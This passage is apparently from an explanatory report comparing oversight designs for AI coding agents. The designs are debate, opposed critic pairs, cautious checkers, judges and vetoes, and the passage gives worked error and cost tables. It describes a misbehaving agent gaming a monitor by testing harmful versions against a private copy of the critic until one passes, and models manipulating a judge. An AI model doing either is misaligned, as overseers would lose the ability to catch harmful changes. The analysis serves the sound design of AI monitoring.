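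There is little direct evidence about unequal opponents. In the nearest experiments, models of different abilities discuss a question together. Wynn and Satija (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that discussion could lower accuracy even when the stronger models outnumbered the weaker ones, because models often gave up right answers to agree. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate* (2025) found that, in groups solving logic puzzles, teammates corrected their errors less often when a stronger model supplied good reasoning (80% of the time) than when a weaker model did (93%). The paper's explanation is that weaker models can't judge the quality of an argument. If that is right, a stronger honest debater won't necessarily help a weak judge.

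Placing the burden of proof on the stronger side helps if that side is stronger because it knows more, as with an agent that wrote the code. It helps much less if the agent is simply more persuasive, because a persuasive agent can meet the burden with a bad case. If the critic is more persuasive, the result is false alarms, as when Kenton and colleagues' critic won almost every exchange until they limited its length.

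Unequal resources matter even between equally capable models. Suppose a critic catches 90% of harmful changes, and a misbehaving agent can privately test its work against a copy of that critic. If the agent writes 20 harmful versions, each with an independent 10% chance of passing, it has an 88% chance of finding at least one that passes, which it can then submit. The true chance is probably lower because real versions would resemble one another, but an overseer still has good reason to deny the agent access to the critic and limit how often it can resubmit.

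### Combining a pair with a cautious rule

*A Proposal for AI Alignment*, a forum post, describes two models with opposed incentives. One gains when the agent is punished, and the other gains when the agent is rewarded. If they agree, their verdict stands. If they disagree, a judge decides, and whichever model was wrong is penalised. The penalty for losing has to be larger than the loss from conceding, or neither model would ever concede.

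If the two models have the error rates from the start of this section and the judge is never wrong, this design reduces both kinds of error. It misses a harmful change only when both models miss it, and raises a false alarm on a harmless change only when both models object to it.

| Correlation between the models' errors | Cases for the judge, out of 1,000 | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
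| 0 | 96 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 48 | 0.55 | 26 |

With a higher correlation, more of the models' errors bypass the judge. The judge also has half as much work, which an overseer who tracks only how often the models disagree might mistake for progress. The post's author accepts that a capable model might manipulate the judge, and assumes that the agent and its evaluators are close in ability.

Another design runs a cautious checker first and sends only the doubtful cases to an opposed pair. With the checker from earlier sections, the overseer could reject whatever the lenient setting rejects, approve whatever the strict setting approves, and have the pair argue about the 149 changes in between. These include 0.8 harmful changes on average. Suppose a neutral judge hears the pair, catches 75% of the harmful changes and rejects 10% of the harmless ones. A cautious judge, who rejects unless the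 case for approval is strong, might catch 95% of the harmful changes and reject 40% of the harmless ones.

| Design | Misses | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 99 | Total cost if a miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient checker alone | 1 | 49.5 | 148.5 | 1,049.5 |
| Strict checker alone | 0.2 | 198 | 217.8 | 398 |
| Doubtful cases to a pair, neutral judge | 0.4 | 64.4 | 104.0 | 464.4 |
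| Doubtful cases to a pair, cautious judge | 0.24 | 108.9 | 132.7 | 348.9 |

The pair produces fewer misses than the lenient checker and fewer false alarms than the strict one, while arguing about only 15% of the changes. A more cautious judge misses fewer harmful changes but raises more false alarms, so which judge is better depends on how bad a miss is. Shared blind spots would remove much of the pair's benefit. If the pair ran on the same model as the checker, and the neutral judge caught only 25% of the harmful changes as a result, the total in the last column would rise from 464 to 864. The pair also never reviews the 0.2 harmful changes that the checker approves with confidence.

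The overseer has to decide what counts as doubtful. Kohli mentions a 2025 method that uses one model's confidence to decide when to call in a person, and warns that disagreement between models is an unreliable signal because correlated models often agree when they are wrong. The overseer could also send the pair a small random sample of confident approvals to see how many harmful changes the checker lets through.

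The overseer could also give one side a veto. Letting the proponent override objections reduces false alarms but increases misses, and it is hard to justify when the proponent is the agent that wrote the code. Giving the opponent a veto has the opposite effect, but an opponent that gains from every rejection will veto everything unless its vetoes are limited. With a limit, the opponent is in effect a single cautious checker, and the limit sets its threshold. If the overseer allows 58 vetoes per 1,000 changes, an opponent with the lenient checker's skill would use them on the most suspicious changes and produce almost exactly the lenient checker's results. With 208 vetoes, it would match the strict checker.
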